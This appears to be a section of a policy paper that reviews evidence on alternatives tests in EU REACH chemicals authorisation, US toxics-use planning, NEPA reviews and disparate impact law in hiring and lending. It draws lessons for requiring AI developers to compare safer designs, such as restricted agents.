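The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to examine rejected designs. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If this liability were strict, it would not require proof of a safer design, whereas the AI LEAD Act's clause on defective design does.

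Officials could use the main powers in these proposals without comparing designs. Congress could add an alternatives test to an approval system by requiring developers to submit a comparison of designs with their applications. Congress would also have to say whether a developer gets approval when the regulator can't tell if a safer design would work.

### Sharing the burden

A law could combine a duty to search for safer designs with a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion that the regulator must accept until someone brings enough evidence against it. If a developer searched reasonably and kept a record, the regulator would presume that no safer design was available. A challenger could rebut this by identifying one. If the developer did not search, the regulator would presume that a safer design existed, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

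Black and colleagues' proposal for lending and hiring models works much the same way, but a company that found a better model and rejected it would also have to prove that it needed the worse one. In the 60% example, the developer had already built the restricted agent, so it would have to explain why its customers needed access to the whole internet. Black and colleagues also warn courts not to accept a company's own definition of good performance without question.

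To stop developers from earning the presumption by searching only unpromising designs, the regulator could publish a short list of designs that every search must include. For an agent, the list might contain a version without internet access, a version that asks a person to approve important actions, and a less capable model.

Regulators could also let anyone propose a specific alternative design with some evidence that it might work. The developer would have to prove that the proposed alternatives wouldn't work, but would not have to rule out every possible design. The General Court took a similar approach in the pigments case when it criticised the Commission for not explaining why companies could not use the alternatives that Sweden had named. The main risk is that a competitor could submit hundreds of weak proposals to delay a release, so the regulator would need to require evidence such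 as a working version or published test results.

When the evidence is close, a regulator may want to approve a system for a short trial. Under REACH, the EU's courts did not let the Commission use temporary permission to make up for missing proof. That makes sense for a carcinogen, because people are exposed to it in the meantime. A trial of an AI agent might be easier to justify if it produced the missing evidence. The developer could give the restricted agent to 50 customers and the full version to another 50 for three months, then compare how many repairs each version completed.

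The limits would have to reduce the danger during the trial. The yearly tonnage limits on the pigments did this, but the instruction to use them only where necessary did not. A trial would also be reasonable only if customers could undo the agent's mistakes. If a single failure could cause a pandemic, the regulator should refuse permission until the developer has removed nearly all doubt.

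## What the test changed in chemicals and public projects

An alternatives test is worth having only if it leads people to choose less harmful options. Chemicals law provides the best evidence, because companies have to report how many tonnes of certain substances they make, import or release. The evidence from American environmental review is weaker. NEPA has covered every federal agency since 1970, so nobody can observe what those agencies would have built without it.

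### Pressure before the test begins

REACH affects companies well before they have to analyse alternatives. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) puts a substance of very high concern on its Candidate List, and suppliers must then tell their customers about it. The agency later recommends some of these substances for the Authorisation List, Annex XIV. A company has to analyse alternatives only when it applies to keep using a substance on Annex XIV, so one that switches earlier never faces the alternatives test.

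Many companies start early. ECHA sent a survey to 554 companies and industry associations in 2019 for *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020), and 96 companies replied. Of these, 36 said the authorisation process had largely prompted them to replace a substance. They gave 48 answers about when they had started.

| Stage | Must companies analyse alternatives? | Share of answers |
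|---|---|---|
| Officials screen the substance | No | 10% |
| ECHA adds it to the Candidate List | No | 25% |
| ECHA recommends it for the Authorisation List | No | 21% |
| The Commission adds it to the Authorisation List | No | 27% |
| Companies apply for authorisation | Yes | 17% |

According to about five in six answers, the work began before the application. The test could still have had an effect, because a company may switch early if it expects to fail it later. The company may also want to avoid the expense of applying, which averaged about €200,000 per use according to ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), or it may have customers who check the Candidate List. The survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

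The sample was also small and unusual. ECHA mostly approached companies that had applied for authorisation or used the substances in their own production, so it probably missed many that had stopped using a substance years earlier. ECHA suspected that some companies used the survey to complain about the rules and exaggerated the cost of switching.

Restrictions, which ban or limit a use across the EU, made up 19% of the reasons companies gave in the survey for replacing substances, and authorisation made up 15%. ECHA describes these as percentages of companies, but they are shares of 265 answers from 81 companies, each of which could choose several. Authorisation was chosen about 40 times, so perhaps half of the companies chose it. Financial benefits from the alternative made up only 2% of the answers. Most of these companies apparently saw little money in switching, which is a good reason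 to think regulation mattered.

### Swedish companies after a listing

Sweden keeps unusually good records of hazardous chemicals because companies there must register those they make or import each year. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) used these records to follow 97 substances from 1992 to 2016. By the end of that period, all were on the Candidate List and 36 had moved to the Authorisation List.

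ECHA estimated what would have happened to the 36 substances if they had not been listed. It combined the records of the other substances, weighting them so that the combination matched the 36 as closely as possible before listing. For example, if use of a solvent had always followed the average for two other substances until it was listed, their average after that date would show roughly how much of it companies would have used without the listing.

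Listing a substance reduced the volume companies used by an estimated 41% compared with what they would otherwise have used. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 3% to 64%. ECHA presents it as the reduction five years after listing, but the calculation averages all the years after listing for which ECHA had data.

ECHA repeated the analysis as if each listing had happened three years earlier and found no effect in those years. The listed substances had therefore not already been falling faster than the others before listing, which makes the result more believable.

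The comparison also removes some of the effect of publicly naming a substance dangerous, because the other 61 substances ended up on the Candidate List too. But it still measures the combined effect of being on the Authorisation List, including the approaching deadline, the cost of applying and the risk of refusal. The data stop in 2016, before the sunset date for some important substances, such as chromium trioxide. Much of the measured fall must therefore have come before the Commission had ruled on anyone's alternatives.

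If companies replaced a listed substance with one from the comparison group, the gap between the groups would exaggerate the benefit. If they used less of both groups because they expected more listings, the gap would understate it. Swedish consumers may also have kept buying imported goods made with the same substances. ECHA acknowledges the problem of imports and says nobody knows whether the result applies to other countries.

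The agency's second case study covered pollutants that factories across Europe reported releasing into water or sending for wastewater treatment. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane, a solvent that can cause cancer, fell by about 66% between 2011 and 2017 relative to a weighted mix of five other pollutants. ECHA couldn't draw a firm conclusion about the other two groups of chemicals. Releases of nonylphenols fell by 74%, but only after a delay, and the result failed a check like the one in the Swedish study. No mix of pollutants matched the earlier record for octylphenols.

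Even the result for 1,2-dichloroethane is weak evidence about the alternatives test, because ECHA measured the effect of the Candidate List. At that stage no company had to show that it lacked an alternative. ECHA thinks the prospect of needing permission later may have contributed to the result.

EU-wide figures also suggest that much of the change came before permission was required. The European Environment Agency reports that registered volumes of substances subject to authorisation fell by about 600 kilotonnes, or 45%, between 2010 and 2021. The decline was about 170 kilotonnes, or 20%, when counted only from the date each substance began to require permission. These figures have no comparison group, so a recession or another law could explain part of either decline.

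An AI regulator might get a similar early response by announcing which features will need approval and when. For example, if developers knew two years ahead that agents allowed to change medical records would need approval, some would build read-only versions before anyone had to compare designs. Advance notice would work less well for a feature that companies invented and released within a few months.

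### Checking the 97% reduction

According to an ECHA report, companies whose permission had expired or was about to expire had first applied to use 19,168 tonnes a year across 24 uses. At review, they asked to continue using only 587 tonnes, a reduction of 97%. A note about changes to the report gives the later figure as 0.9 kilotonnes, which would make the reduction 95%, but the detailed figures support 0.6 kilotonnes and 97%.

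The arithmetic is right, but the interpretation is less certain.

| | Uses | Original volume | Volume at review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company asked to continue | 8 | 12,190 tonnes | 587 tonnes | 95% |
| Company did not ask | 16 | 6,978 tonnes | Counted as 0 | 100% |

If a company didn't apply to keep using a substance, ECHA counted that use as having ended. This is reasonable, because continuing would have been illegal, but the company might have closed the business or moved it abroad instead of finding a safer substance. One foreign-owned company that used less than 10 kilograms of 1,2-dichloroethane a year to develop a cancer treatment moved this work out of the EU because it thought an application would create too much uncertainty.

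The original volumes are also the amounts companies requested, which can be much larger than the amounts they use. Applicants requested permission for about 320,000 tonnes a year of DEHP, a plastic softener, but by 2020 the EU was using less than 10,000. Part of that difference arose because manufacturers left the market. The EU also restricted DEHP in many products from July 2020, so not all of the decline was due to the authorisation process.

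ECHA also points out that nobody had applied to use 15 of the 43 substances whose application deadlines had passed by the end of 2020. It treats this as evidence that companies had replaced them, though elsewhere in the report it accepts that some companies may have stopped using them without a replacement. Nine of the 15 are phthalates, a family of chemicals used mainly to soften plastics, so the 15 are not independent successes.

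There can be several reasons why companies don't apply for permission to keep using a listed chemical, as happened on Murano, the Venetian island famous for its glass. Glassmakers there used arsenic trioxide, which causes cancer, and had to either apply for permission or find a substitute. The Italian government paid for research that found a workable mixture of other chemicals. Some glassmakers adopted substitutes, and others stopped making the kinds of glass that needed arsenic. The average concentration of arsenic in the island's air fell by 98%. The listing clearly contributed, but so did the publicly funded research.

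### How often companies got permission

Campaigners counted 185 authorisations and no refusals up to the first lead chromates ruling in 2019. The European Commission has been somewhat stricter since. CDX, a service that helps manufacturers track chemical rules, reports that the Commission's list of decisions now includes some refused or withdrawn applications, including some for lead chromates and certain uses of chromium trioxide. The Commission can also approve part of a request, as it did for an Italian company's use of chromium trioxide in February 2026, according to its summary (European Commission, 2026).

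Applying is expensive, so companies with an easy substitute have good reason not to apply. The remaining applicants should include many that have no alternative, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that officials were lenient.

For about a quarter of the uses that ECHA examined, applicants had already identified feasible alternatives and wanted time to introduce them. Such a delay can be lawful and sensible if a factory has to replace its equipment. For 42% of the uses, ECHA's committees recommended a shorter permission than the applicant wanted, because the applicant hadn't convincingly ruled out alternatives over the coming years or because its assessment of risks or benefits was weak. On average, applicants asked for 11.5 years and the committees recommended 8.8.

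These figures support the complaint that when officials had doubts, they granted a shorter permission instead of refusing one. The figures don't show how many applicants had a suitable alternative when they got permission. The lead chromates judgments are better evidence that the Commission granted a permission it should not have, but they concern only one company's application.

Applicants also overestimated what society would lose if they had to stop using the chemicals. ChemSec's *Lost at SEA* cites an ECHA review of the first 100 opinions, which found such overestimates in 75% of cases. For carcinogens, applicants put the benefits of continued use at €41.4 billion a year, while ECHA's experts put them at €8.7 billion. The remaining health risks came to about €0.5 billion a year, including a worst-case estimate of 124 fatal cancers.

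Even after officials had cut the claimed benefits by almost four-fifths, they were still many times larger than the health costs, which suggests that refusing every applicant would have been a mistake. But ECHA's experts did not calculate losses that applicants had left out, and they could not put a monetary value on every kind of harm.

ClientEarth's *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021) objects that the Commission insisted on using continued use of a hazardous substance as the starting point for the assessment. Several EU countries had wanted to start from a world without the substance, so that an applicant would have to justify adding it. ClientEarth argues that the Commission's approach draws attention to what the applicant would lose and away from what makers of safer substitutes would gain. An AI regulator would face the same choice of starting point, and the problem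 could get worse as more customers came to depend on an existing agent.

Slow decisions can favour applicants too, because companies that apply in time can keep using the substance while they wait. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in 2024 that the Commission was taking more than a year on average to prepare decisions, although its deadline was three months. Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation* reports that the Commission denied that the delays came from leniency and blamed the growing number of applications.

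### The abandoned revision of REACH

The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH, partly to simplify authorisation. Five years later, its vice-president Stéphane Séjourné promised fewer individual authorisations and more general restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by "speeding up procedures"* (2025). This would have meant fewer arguments about whether a particular company had an alternative, because officials would instead have decided which uses to ban or limit for everyone.

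The revision failed before it reached the European Parliament. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose a revision, arguing that companies needed legal certainty and predictability. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that chemical industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

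The authorisation rules therefore remain in force. Lorusso wrote in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (September 2026) that major reforms no longer seemed to be under consideration, although the Commission could still make technical changes to the annexes.

The EU may keep moving towards general restrictions anyway. In April 2025 ECHA proposed an EU-wide restriction on chromium trioxide and related substances, which have drawn more applications for authorisation than almost any other substances. The Commission has extended many of the existing chromium authorisations to July 2030, according to CDX. After a decade of judging applications one at a time, the EU seems to prefer common rules where hundreds of companies use a substance in similar ways.

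### Massachusetts: a plan with no duty to follow it

Massachusetts tried a much lighter version of the test. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals to report their use every year, pay a fee and prepare a plan every two years. In the plan, companies must identify ways to use less of each chemical and assess whether they are practical and affordable. A certified planner must approve the plan, but the company decides whether to carry out any of it and gives the state only a summary.

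According to the state's figures, companies cut their use of the chemicals by about 40% between 1990 and 2000, and their toxic waste by about 58%, after adjusting for changes in production. In a 1997 evaluation of the programme, about four in five companies surveyed said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. The evaluation estimated the programme's total costs since 1990 at about $77 million and its benefits at about $91 million, not counting any benefits to health or the environment.

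If the planning saved money, companies arguably should have done it without a law, but managers may never have asked their engineers to look for such savings. The act also paid for a research institute and free technical advice, which may have mattered as much as the plans. Other laws were changing at the same time, and an international treaty required companies to give up a common cleaning solvent, 1,1,1-trichloroethane.

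Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, made a better comparison by following about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states whose rules required or encouraged this kind of planning. Factories under such rules reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than similar factories elsewhere. The effect seemed to fade after about six years, which makes sense if companies find the cheap improvements first.

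In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear found that up to 40% of the fall in reported releases might have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Suppose a factory must report a chemical if it uses 10,000 pounds or more. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, the public record shows its releases falling to zero, although almost nothing has changed.

This is still the best evidence for a weak duty for AI developers. A law that required them to look for safer designs, but not to adopt any, might produce a burst of cheap improvements in its first few years. It would probably do less about a dangerous feature that earned a lot of money. Chemical companies often save money by buying less of a chemical, whereas an AI developer that removes a popular feature may lose customers.

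### California's slow list

California's Safer Consumer Products programme requires a fuller comparison, but only for combinations of product and chemical that the Department of Toxic Substances Control has listed, such as carpets containing PFAS ("forever chemicals"). Manufacturers of a listed product must remove the chemical, stop selling the product in California or analyse the alternatives in two stages. After the analysis, the department can respond with anything from a request for more information to a ban.

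The legislature passed the underlying law in 2008, the programme's rules took effect in October 2013, and the first listing followed in July 2017. By October 2023 the department had listed seven combinations:

- children's foam sleeping mats with certain flame retardants
- spray foam insulation with a chemical that can cause asthma
- paint strippers with methylene chloride
- carpets and rugs with PFAS
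- PFAS treatments for fabric and leather
- nail products with toluene
- car tyres with 6PPD

Each of California's seven listings covers many brands, but seven is still few compared with the 54 entries on ECHA's Authorisation List after its first decade. The effect of the California listings is also hard to isolate. Before the listing for paint strippers with methylene chloride took effect, several large retailers had already promised to stop selling them, and the federal government banned them for consumers a few months after it took effect.

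In the tyre listing, no alternative was ready. 6PPD, which stops rubber from cracking, turns into a substance that kills coho salmon when rain washes it off roads. In March 2024 a group of tyre makers submitted the first stage of their analysis, which identified several candidates for further study but no substitute they could use immediately. The test has so far led to a shared research plan, which may prove valuable, but not to a safer tyre.

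In 2022 the California legislature let the department rely on existing studies of alternatives instead of always waiting for manufacturers to write their own. An AI regulator would need a similar power from the start. California listed about seven types of product in ten years. At that pace, the regulator would spend nearly a year and a half on each type, and many AI models would be obsolete before their developers had finished the analysis.

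### Whether NEPA changed decisions

The evidence on NEPA is not as good as the Swedish chemical records. Researchers have mostly had to ask officials what would have happened without the law, or examine individual projects.

Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service for his book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). Both agencies had to hire environmental specialists to write impact statements, and Taylor found that these specialists could influence projects from the inside. Their influence depended on people outside the agency who could read the statement, criticise it and sue. An engineer who might have ignored a biologist's advice had to take it more seriously if a court could stop the project. The resulting changes were mostly modest and reduced a project's harm without defeating its purpose.

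This supports the view of Kanatas and Smith that mitigation is the more useful half of an impact statement. It is also hard to credit the alternatives analysis in particular, because the specialists, public comments and lawsuits all arrived at the same time. Taylor's evidence is now more than 40 years old and covers two agencies that faced unusually strong opposition.

*The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a study by the Council on Environmental Quality, collected the views of people who had worked with the law for up to 25 years. They believed that NEPA had made agencies consider environmental effects and listen to the public. But they reported that agencies sometimes began the environmental study after they had effectively made their decision. Some agencies concentrated on producing "litigation-proof" documents, which took more time and money but were not necessarily better. The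 Council oversees NEPA and many of its sources had built careers around it, so the criticisms are probably more informative than the praise.

A few decisions seem to have changed because agencies studied alternatives. In the early 1990s the Department of Energy was under pressure to choose a new reactor to make tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. The energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress in 1992 "thank God for NEPA", because the process had kept him from committing too soon to a technology that would have been wrong for the country. The government never built the reactor, and later made tritium in an existing commercial one. The end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for tritium, so the study was not the only reason the reactor wasn't built.

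The Corps also changed its mind about the Marion reservoir, but only after opponents won their lawsuit. It based the reversal on the Clean Water Act, which limits what the Corps may permit when a less damaging option is practicable. Under NEPA alone, it could still have approved the dam.

Cases like these show that comparing alternatives can change a decision, but not how often it does. People remember and write about dramatic reversals. An agency that moved a road to avoid a wetland might leave no record of its first plan. Another agency that had already chosen its route might add two unattractive options to the statement for show. A researcher who read only the final documents could easily mistake the second agency's comparison for a real one, or the first's for a formality.

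### What the studies and lawsuits cost

The time and money spent on NEPA reviews are easier to count, though agencies keep poor records of them. The Council on Environmental Quality found that 1,276 impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of about 3.5 years. These periods include time when a project was waiting for money or the applicant was changing its plans, so NEPA did not cause all of the delay. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement, and as much as $85 million for one.

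Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, examined 355 major projects that had completed impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court before construction, and 89% of those cases included a claim under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). They challenged nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and half of the pipelines. A law meant to protect the environment was therefore often an obstacle to cleaner energy, which is a serious harm if a solar farm would have replaced a coal plant.

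These litigation rates don't show whether NEPA improved decisions. A lawsuit may expose a bad project or delay a good one. The threat of a lawsuit can also improve a project that nobody ends up challenging, which these rates wouldn't capture. The cases also weren't all about alternatives, since opponents could complain that an agency had underestimated a project's effects or failed to consult the public.

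Agencies usually win NEPA cases. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster building, counted 387 cases in the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022, of which agencies won about 80%. On average, a case ended 4.2 years after the government approved the project. An opponent with a weak argument could therefore cause a long delay, although not every project had to stop while the court considered the case.

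A four-year delay would be far more damaging for an AI system than for a bridge. If Congress let outsiders challenge a developer's comparison of designs, it would need to set short deadlines and perhaps require challengers to name a specific safer design. But Taylor's findings suggest that without outside challenges, the people inside a company who favoured the safer design would lose much of their influence.

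### A weaker duty since 2025

Congress tried to speed up NEPA reviews in 2023 by setting a two-year deadline for most impact statements and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. The Supreme Court and the White House went much further in 2025.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected it because the board had not fully examined the effects of extra drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast. In May the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects that it did not regulate.

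In his majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh told judges to defer to agencies on how broad and detailed their studies should be, as long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The case was not about alternatives, but this deference would ordinarily cover which alternatives to examine. Kavanaugh added that a flaw in the study does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval, unless there is reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project after a better study. A challenger may now have to show that a missing alternative could have changed the agency's decision, which is difficult when the agency never studied that alternative.

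The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its national regulations, effective April 2025. Many agencies issued new procedures that summer, and some moved much of the detail into guidance, which is easier to change and harder to enforce in court.

NEPA still requires agencies to consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including no action. But agencies now have more freedom to decide what is reasonable, and courts have less reason to overrule them. If Congress copied NEPA's wording into an AI law, a developer could probably satisfy it by comparing its preferred model with one weak alternative and with not releasing anything. To require more, Congress would have to write the details into the law, including which safer designs a developer must study and what a court should do if the developer leaves one out.

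## What the test changed in lending and hiring

Employers and lenders don't have to report how often they switch to a less discriminatory practice, so discrimination law has no records like Sweden's on chemicals. The public evidence is mostly court decisions, with a little information about what companies do before anyone sues.

### How often claimants win

Selmi (2006) examined the outcomes of reported disparate impact cases about employment in selected years from 1983 to 2002. Claimants succeeded in 19.2% of 130 appeals and 25.1% of 171 district court cases. The district court successes included claimants who had only survived an early attempt to end the case. Among district court decisions on the merits, the success rate was 16.9%. In other studies he cites, the rate for employment discrimination cases in general was about 35%.

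About half of the successful district court cases also included a successful claim of intentional discrimination, so disparate impact law may have made little difference in those cases. Two decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Hart (2014) also concluded that disparate impact claims very rarely succeed.

These counts cover whole cases, and many claimants lose before anyone discusses alternatives. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang (2024) examined the alternatives step itself. They found 40 to 50 cases in which claimants tried to prove a less discriminatory alternative and failed, and none in which a claimant ultimately won that way. Although King and Wang work for Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers, they think the step has failed because workers lack the data, money and expertise to design a better selection method.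 Black and colleagues give much the same reason for moving the duty to companies.

A low success rate could also mean that employers were obeying the law. Selmi explains that in the 1970s many claimants beat employers that had done little to check whether their tests predicted job performance. Employers then started checking, so later claimants faced better-prepared employers. Disparate impact law therefore probably changed how employers chose tests. But an employer can show that its test predicts performance without looking for another test that predicts it equally well and excludes fewer people.

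Since 1991, workers who prove intentional discrimination have been able to claim compensatory and punitive damages, which are not available for disparate impact. A lawyer with a strong case therefore has a good financial reason to argue intent rather than disparate impact, and the court then never reaches the alternatives step.

### What courts accept as an alternative

A claimant has to prove that the alternative would both work and reduce the disparity. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981), one of the cases King and Wang describe, Hispanic auditors showed that oral interviews would be less discriminatory than a written exam, but they lost because they had no evidence that interviews would pick good auditors. In *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* (1990), women who wanted to be firefighters proposed a different way of scoring the exam. The highest-scoring woman had ranked 334th and the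 city hired about 40 people a year, so the court doubted that rescoring would get any woman hired.

*Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) followed this pattern. Black and Hispanic police officers in Massachusetts challenged the process cities used to promote officers to sergeant, which combined a written exam with a rating for education and experience. The trial judge found that the exam had a disparate impact in Boston but was a valid way to choose sergeants. The officers proposed adding structured interviews, performance reviews or an assessment centre, where candidates work through simulated tasks. The First Circuit appeals court held that they had too little evidence that these additions would both make the selection more accurate and reduce the disparity.

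Later that year the same court let a different group of claimants take their case further. Between 1999 and 2006, the Boston Police Department tested the hair of thousands of officers, cadets and applicants for drugs. Ten Black people who tested positive for cocaine, but denied using it, lost a job or job offer or were suspended. Their experts said the test could not always distinguish drug use from contact with drugs in the surroundings, and that Black hair was more likely to absorb such contamination, especially after certain cosmetic treatments.

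More than 98% of Black people and more than 99% of white people passed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's usual rule of thumb treats a gap as a warning sign when one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's, and here the figure was about 99%. But because so few people failed, a one-point gap meant that Black people failed at least twice as often. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so the court declined to follow the rule of thumb.

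AI regulators could easily make the same mistake if they compared two agents' success rates instead of their failure rates.

The officers proposed that the department keep the hair test for everyone and give a series of random urine tests to the few who failed it. It would punish only people who also failed a urine test. Judge William Kayatta (2016), in *Jones v. City of Boston*, gave several reasons why a jury could accept this alternative:

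- It kept the main advantage of the hair test, which quickly cleared more than 98% of the people tested.
- The department already used urine tests on officers it suspected and on those returning after drug treatment, so it could hardly call them unreliable or too expensive.
- Nobody disputed that urine tests were no more likely to produce false positives for Black people than for white people. If the jury believed the officers' experts, the second test would clear some Black officers whom the hair test had wrongly identified, and this would necessarily reduce the disparity. The officers didn't need a new statistical study to prove it.

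Replacing hair tests entirely with urine tests would have been harder to defend. Urine tests detect cocaine for only about two days, while hair tests can detect it for up to 90, so the department would have had to test thousands of people very often. The officers dropped that proposal on appeal.

They also had to show that the department had refused the alternative. Their expert had suggested it in a written statement in June 2003, so the court let the claim continue only for officers whom the department had punished after receiving that statement. Kayatta noted that "refuses" could have several other meanings, but the court used this one by default because both sides had relied on the same earlier cases.

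An AI law with the same wording would protect only people harmed after someone had suggested the safer design. A developer could escape liability by avoiding suggestions of safer designs, which is a good reason to leave that wording out.

The court didn't decide whether the hair test was unlawful and sent the case back to the trial court. According to AP's *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023), the city dropped the test in 2021 and later paid $2.6 million to three officers and a cadet. The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but the officers had filed it in 2005, and 16 years is far too long to wait for a safer AI agent.

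*Jones* suggests that a claimant has the best chance when proposing a safeguard to add to the baseline design, especially one the company already uses elsewhere. If the maker of the bug-fixing agent requires human approval for repairs at banks, for example, it will struggle to argue that approval is unworkable at hospitals. A claimant who proposed a completely different model would need evidence of how well it worked, as with the assessment centre in *Lopez*.

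### What companies do before anyone sues

Some employers look for alternatives. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), the county had surveyed the firefighter exams of more than 100 cities and counties. The court called this search "extensive" and ruled for the county. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), a judge found that a fire department had met its obligation to investigate alternatives. Both employers kept their tests, so neither case is evidence of an employer adopting an alternative.

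Better evidence of switching comes from pymetrics, a company that used games to assess job applicants. The company said it tested each hiring model against the 80% rule and adjusted or rejected those that failed. Christo Wilson and colleagues examined its source code in 2021 and confirmed that the process worked as described. However, pymetrics had paid for the audit, and the researchers didn't assess whether the games predicted job performance. A company that stops at 80% may also overlook a model that would reach 95% with no loss of accuracy.

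Much of the pressure on lenders to look for less discriminatory models came from federal supervisors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in January 2025 that its examiners had used freely available software to build alternatives to some credit card lenders' scoring models. The results suggested that lenders could reduce racial disparities while predicting repayment about as well. The CFPB told these lenders to test their models for disparities and to consider less discriminatory versions. By then it expected lenders to search for alternatives regularly, but no regulation specified how thoroughly they had to search or how much accuracy they had to give up.

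That helps explain why practice varies. Some lenders use employment law's 80% figure to trigger a search, instead of Upstart's 90%. No representative survey seems to show how many lenders search or how often they adopt what they find. The interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* probably overstate how common searches are, because they were with a small number of people who work on fair lending.

Companies such as Zest AI and FairPlay sell software that searches for fairer lending models, and they advertise higher approval rates for minority applicants. Even if accurate, these claims aren't evidence of what the alternatives test achieved, because a lender could approve more people of every race by replacing an old scoring formula with a better one. To document that it adopted a fairer model, a lender would have to publish the disparity and accuracy of that model and the ones it rejected, tested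 on the same applicants. Few lenders, if any, have done this, and Upstart has come closest.

### The federal government withdraws

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate impact enforcement a low priority and to reconsider their rules on it. He argued in the executive order that disparate impact liability pressures companies to balance their decisions by race and conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. That summer the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

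The CFPB removed the test from its credit rules in April 2026, citing the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing statutes that refer to the effects of a practice, and the CFPB said the credit statute contains no such language.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit law against many lenders that aren't banks, followed on August 7. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, describes the decision as bringing the agency into line with other regulators. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency justified the decision by saying that it had no authority to bring discrimination cases without evidence of intent, and that such cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

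On October 29 the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts sued to overturn the CFPB's changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such lawsuit. In a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the challengers point out that the old rule prohibited practices with discriminatory effects only if those practices had no legitimate business justification, which on their view meant that a lender never had to abandon a practice it needed.

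They also say that lenders still rejected applicants of color for mortgages more often in 2023, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This is evidence of a continuing problem, but it doesn't show how much the alternatives test had reduced it.

The government's point about race has some merit, because a lender that chooses a model for its smaller racial disparity is paying attention to race, and a fixed threshold such as 90% can start to look like a target. But the chosen model doesn't have to use any applicant's race, and if two models predict equally well, the lender has to choose between them somehow. King and Wang argue, from the employers' side, that a company can lawfully aim for a smaller disparity while developing a model, as long as it doesn't adjust the selections afterwards.

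This constitutional dispute wouldn't carry over to most AI risks. A developer that disconnects an agent from the internet, for example, isn't treating anyone differently because of race. Complaints about cost and vague standards, which also feature in the lawsuits against state rules, would still apply.

### States keep the test alive

New Jersey adopted the strongest of these rules in December 2025. It covers employment, housing, home lending and other areas, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that, according to the association's complaint, a business in housing or home lending must prove that no less discriminatory practice would achieve the same goal. If so, the rule is one of the few in the United States that come close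 to the strict duty in REACH.

The association, which represents more than 2,000 companies, sued on September 3, 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with federal law and pushes lenders towards decisions based on race. It also objects that a claimant can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is statistically meaningful. If that description is accurate, a lender might have to prove that no better model exists before anyone has good evidence that its current model causes a disparity. A law for AI could avoid this by requiring some evidence of risk before the burden of proof moves to the developer.

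*As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported on September 3 that California legislators had also passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement of discrimination laws in lending and housing. The state already had new rules for employers that use automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025. These rules don't require employers to search for a less biased system, but they reward a careful search by letting a court consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

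Massachusetts has shown that a state can enforce the existing law against a lender that uses an AI model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models properly for disparate impact, and that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing its models. The settlement did not establish that Earnest had broken the law.

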